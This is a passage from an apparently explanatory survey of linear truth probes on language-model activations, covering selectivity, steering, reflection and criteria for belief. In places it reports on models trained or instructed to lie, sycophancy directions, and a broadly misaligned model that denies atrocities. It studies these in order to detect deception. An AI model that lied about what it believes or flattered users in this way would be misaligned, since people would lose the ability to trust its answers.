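The large network is no better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

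*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether performance on random labels depends only on the probe. An activation carries information about which word the model is reading, and this helps a probe predict random labels too. The paper's prompting-based probe reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the study, although the other tests had suggested the opposite.

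Control tasks have a more serious limit for truth probes, because a probe can be highly selective without detecting truth. Random labels are unrelated to emotional tone or plausibility, so a probe that detects tone would do badly on them and well on any dataset where tone and truth agree. The claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property in question is therefore too strong.

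### What else a successful probe might track

To rule out a specific alternative, researchers need examples on which it disagrees with truth.

| What the probe might track | Data that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How plausible the text is | negated statements, whose most probable ending is often false |
| What most people believe | misconceptions that the model corrects when asked; facts invented for a single prompt |
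| What a character in the text believes | false claims the character would accept, matched with false claims the character would reject |
| What the model is about to say | questions that the model can answer but answers falsely |

Plausibility is the easiest of these to test, and simple plausibility does not explain the best results. Popular belief is harder to test because it agrees with truth on uncontroversial statements like those that Marks and Tegmark used. Common misconceptions can help distinguish popular belief from truth, but only if the model doesn't share them.

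Facts invented for a single prompt avoid this problem because the public has no opinion about them. The queue puzzles in Jayabahu's game use such facts, but the joint probe was trained on similar puzzles. A more direct test would train a probe on common knowledge and apply it to the queue puzzles.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests the third alternative using historical figures. For each figure, the researchers wrote false statements that the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Then they trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 historical figures. The copies almost always took on the identity, but the probe's scores for the figures'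 false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

This is good evidence that the probe wasn't simply following the character. But the false beliefs averaged 0.43 after training, which implies an average of about 0.38 before it. Even before training, the probe placed these old errors, which once seemed reasonable, more than a third of the way from false to true. The paper acknowledges that the probe may respond partly to likelihood or coherence.

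Researchers can use models that lie on purpose or were trained to lie to separate truth from the answer a model is about to give, as in the experiments with Alice and Bob and with allies and rivals. Lu, who tested correctness against the model's opinion of its own answer, also estimated a correctness direction and an endorsement direction. Lu calculated both from the average activations of four groups of answers, sorted by whether they were right and whether the model endorsed them. The endorsement direction transferred between mathematics and film questions above chance in all four models. When correctness and endorsement disagreed, the correctness direction ranked the answers the wrong way round in every case.

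That is a problem for anyone who wants a probe to catch false statements that the model believes, but it is much less of a problem for the idea that probes can detect beliefs. Which alternative explanations need to be ruled out depends on what the probe is supposed to measure.

### Changing activations along a probe's direction

A probe only reads activations. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and compare the new output with the original output.

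Marks and Tegmark first located the activations that affect whether Llama-2-13B labels a statement TRUE or FALSE. They gave the model two labelled statements, followed by the unlabelled claim that Chicago is in Canada. They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, then copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time. Three groups of copied activations made the model more likely to answer TRUE: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the activations at the end of the statement store whether it is true.

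In the main experiment, they shifted that group along a probe's direction. They set the size of the shift so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. They added the shift to false statements and subtracted it from true ones. The statements were about Spanish translations, and the probes had been trained on other topics.

Let *D* be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a set of statements. For false statements, the effect of the shift is

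(*D* for false statements after the shift − *D* for false statements before it) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements before it)

If *D* is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the −0.4 to 0.3, the effect is 0.7/1.0 = 0.7. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model treated false statements just like true ones. The same calculation in reverse gives the effect on true statements.

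| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
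| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of probe classified the Spanish translations about equally well, but intervening with the difference in means usually had the largest effect, especially on the smaller model. A short calculation helps explain why. Let Δ be the mean activation of true statements minus that of false ones. A linear probe with weights *w* scores true statements higher than false ones by *w* · Δ on average, and adding Δ to an activation raises its score by the same amount. This holds for every linear probe, so if the later layers use some unknown direction to represent truth, adding Δ moves the activation the right way along it. A shift derived from another probe is guaranteed to match the gap between true and false statements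 only on that probe's scores.

The rule for choosing the size of the shift also favours difference in means, whose shift is Δ itself. For any other probe, the shift is the projection of Δ onto *w*, which is shorter than Δ. For example, if Δ = (2, 0) and *w* = (1, −1), the shift is (1, −1), whose length is 1.41 instead of 2. Part of the advantage of difference in means may therefore come from its larger shift.

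The same property makes a successful shift hard to interpret, because Δ contains everything that differs on average between the true and false training texts. In the last row, for example, the difference-in-means direction from a probe for likely text changed many of the model's verdicts, even though that probe is a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because likelihood and truth are closely correlated for Spanish translations. A good test would be to repeat the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation reverses. If the direction works by changing apparent plausibility, it should push those verdicts the wrong way.

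Still, a direction learned from cities or numbers changed verdicts about Spanish words, which is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than the probe's accuracy alone. This evidence applies most directly to prompts that ask for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. It leaves open whether the model relies on the same direction when it writes an email.

### Reflection and steering

Mallen and colleagues used a reflection instead of a shift. If *h* is an activation, *μ* is the mean activation and *w* is the probe's vector scaled to length 1, the new activation is

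*h*′ = *h* − 2[(*h* − *μ*) · *w*]*w*

If the mean activation scores 1 along *w* and a particular activation scores 3, the reflected activation scores −1, as far below the mean as the original was above it. The reflection changes nothing at right angles to *w*. Unlike a fixed shift, it moves high-scoring and low-scoring activations in opposite directions.

Mallen and colleagues measured how well the quirky models' output still matched Bob's answers after the reflection. Difference in means again had a much larger effect than logistic regression. The effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means probes had transferred best. They caution that this may be because the model handles unusual activations poorly, since errors can build up over the remaining layers.

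The choice of outcome may matter too. When a model answers as Bob, it follows his false rule, so there is no obvious reason why a direction that represents the true answer would affect Bob's answer, even if the model relied on that direction when answering as Alice.

Ying and colleagues compared general and specific truth directions by steering, which means adding the same vector to the activations on every question. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as two people's names. They measured the change in

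log *P*(right answer) − log *P*(wrong answer)

Steering along directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, so the right answer became about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects were larger when the model was already confident in the right answer, and small when it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence more than it corrected its mistakes.

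One explanation is that the test involved only factual recall, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may combine specific ones, so that a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it as a unit. If so, it could be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

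The results don't rule out that the model uses the general direction to judge statements. Steering added the same vector before the true answer and the false one, and it is unclear why that should improve recall. Marks and Tegmark asked whether moving a statement's activation changes the model's verdict on it, which is closer to the usual meaning of "representing truth".

### Why prediction and use come apart

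Suppose two numbers in an activation both equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second number is perfectly accurate, but changing that number does not affect the model's output. Conversely, pushing an activation in the direction of the word "TRUE" may change a model's verdict even if that direction does not distinguish true from false statements in ordinary text.

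Jayabahu found something similar in the secret-bit game. Although the joint probe was perfect on the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along joint-probe directions made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. For an instructed Gemma model on rival trials where the true bit was 1, steering along the joint direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%. Steering along the ally-only direction, which predicted the truth less accurately, moved it between 16% and 93%.

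This makes sense if the ally-only direction lies closer to the answer the model is about to give. But even the large effect doesn't show that the model was using the truth, because each push was the same on every trial and may just have made the model more likely to answer 1.

A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a feature. The model may hold several copies of the feature and still use the others after one is changed. When Jayabahu removed a direction from the activations, a probe could still decode the bit. The change may also come after the model has already copied the information to other tokens. A small push may have no effect, and a large one may produce an activation so unusual that the model stops working properly. Researchers may also be measuring an output that doesn't depend on truth.

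A successful intervention is more informative, especially if random directions of the same length have no effect and the result holds when the model answers in a different code, such as "X" for true and "Y" for false. Changing the code would help show that the intervention affects the model's verdict and not just one word.

### Four conditions for belief

A model can use a representation without that representation being a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, so a representation can be more or less belief-like.

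| Condition | What it requires | Evidence on contrast-pair probes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | mostly right answers on subjects the model should know | mean accuracy of 84% for logistic regression and 71% for CCS in the original tests |
| Coherence | consistent scores for negations, paraphrases and combinations of claims | CCS is about 70% accurate on compound statements |
| Uniformity | the same way of reading the representation on every subject | logistic regression usually transfers from Alice to Bob; CCS is less reliable |
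| Use | the model draws on the representation in deciding what to write | shifts along CCS directions change verdicts, strongly in some conditions and weakly in others |

A probe's accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why a model succeeds at its tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't assume this about monetary policy. Probes should therefore be tested on claims that the model almost certainly knows. But on such claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online", so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model represents truth.

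A probe fails Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition if its sign has to change between datasets, however well it separates true statements from false ones. If "true" lies at one end of a direction for statements about cities and at the other end for statements about numbers, they count this as two ways of reading the representation. The transfer tests by Burns and colleagues allowed sign changes, so they don't show whether CCS meets the condition.

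To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. When researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it recommends a newspaper instead. This would be better evidence of belief than a changed verdict of TRUE or FALSE, because nobody asked the model whether the claim about umbrellas was true.

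Such tests are hard to design because a model's output depends on more than its beliefs. Truer beliefs could help both an honest model and a deceptive one perform better, but the two would write different things. Researchers would need to know roughly what the model is trying to do before they could predict how a change in belief should affect its output.

### Why negation consistency is not enough

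CCS checks only one part of coherence, a claim's consistency with its negation. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" a probability of 0.8. Coherence also requires the probability that both claims are true to be between 0.7 and 0.8. It can't be above 0.8, because the second claim has to be true for both to be true. It can't be below 0.7, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

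A probe that gave the combined claim 0.1 and its negation 0.9 would violate this badly, but it would still pass the negation test on all three claims. The test compares each claim only with its own negation, so many arbitrary rules can pass it, as the proofs about CCS showed.

The usual way of scoring contrast pairs makes the consistency test even easier to pass. The probe only compares the two texts, so it always accepts exactly one of the two answers, even if its weights are random. Its consistency therefore comes from the scoring rule and is not evidence about the model.

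A better test would use question-answer pairs that make the same claim in different words. For example, a coherent probe should accept both "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris outside France? No", or neither. The CCS loss never compares such pairs. Even so, a probe could pass many of these tests by tracking someone else's coherent view of the world rather than the model's.

### Objections to the conditions

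Herrmann and Levinstein require a method for finding a model's beliefs to be accurate, even though beliefs can be false, as they may be in the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents. They considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but rejected the idea because reasonableness is harder to test. They propose validating a method on claims the model should know, then using it to look for false beliefs elsewhere. This depends on uniformity, because the method has to work the same way where nobody can check its results.

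But a model might track truth well without being uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic condition, since a representation that differed for every subject would be of little use to anyone trying to read it. They also expect the condition to become easier to meet as methods improve. For example, if a model judges "A and B" at a later layer than "A", a method that chose the right layer for each could count as uniform, although a single probe would not.

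A different objection is that researchers might not need to examine a model's internal representations to infer its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model's behaviour gives too little evidence for this, partly because nobody can pay it to bet honestly. Smolin and Wilder (2026) give some reason to doubt their argument in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred beliefs from models' outputs and concluded that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs". Their argument concerns whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict its behaviour, and that doesn't require the model to have any particular internal representation.

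Combining the two approaches is probably better than relying on either alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compared probe scores with two behavioural tests. In the first, the model had apparently made a false claim, and the researchers asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

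| Training | Rise in probe score | Stands by the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer programme of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training that made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Both kinds of evidence suggest that the first model was mostly acting. The other two models are harder to compare, because the misaligned model's probe score rose much more, but it stood by its claims slightly less often. The false claims also differed. The first two rows concern historical beliefs, while the last probe score concerns claims such as denials of atrocities. For individual claims made by the historical characters, a higher probe score weakly predicted that the model would stand by the claim (*r* = 0.21).

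When a model abandons a claim under challenge, it may have changed its mind, but it may also be deferring to the user or never have believed the claim. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that to conclude from a reversed answer that a belief changed, one would have to know what else the model believed, what it took the challenge to be evidence for, and whether its replies expressed its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition doesn't settle whether a belief changed, because it applies to beliefs at a single moment. They leave open how stable a belief must be over time, but suggest that some stability within a conversation may be a reasonable requirement.

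Philosophers also disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this as highly controversial even for the most advanced systems. Someone who thinks belief requires a body, or a stake in the outcome, won't accept these four conditions as sufficient. The dispute matters less for monitoring, because a direction that reliably tracked what a model treats as true, and that the model relied on, would be useful whether or not it counted as a belief.
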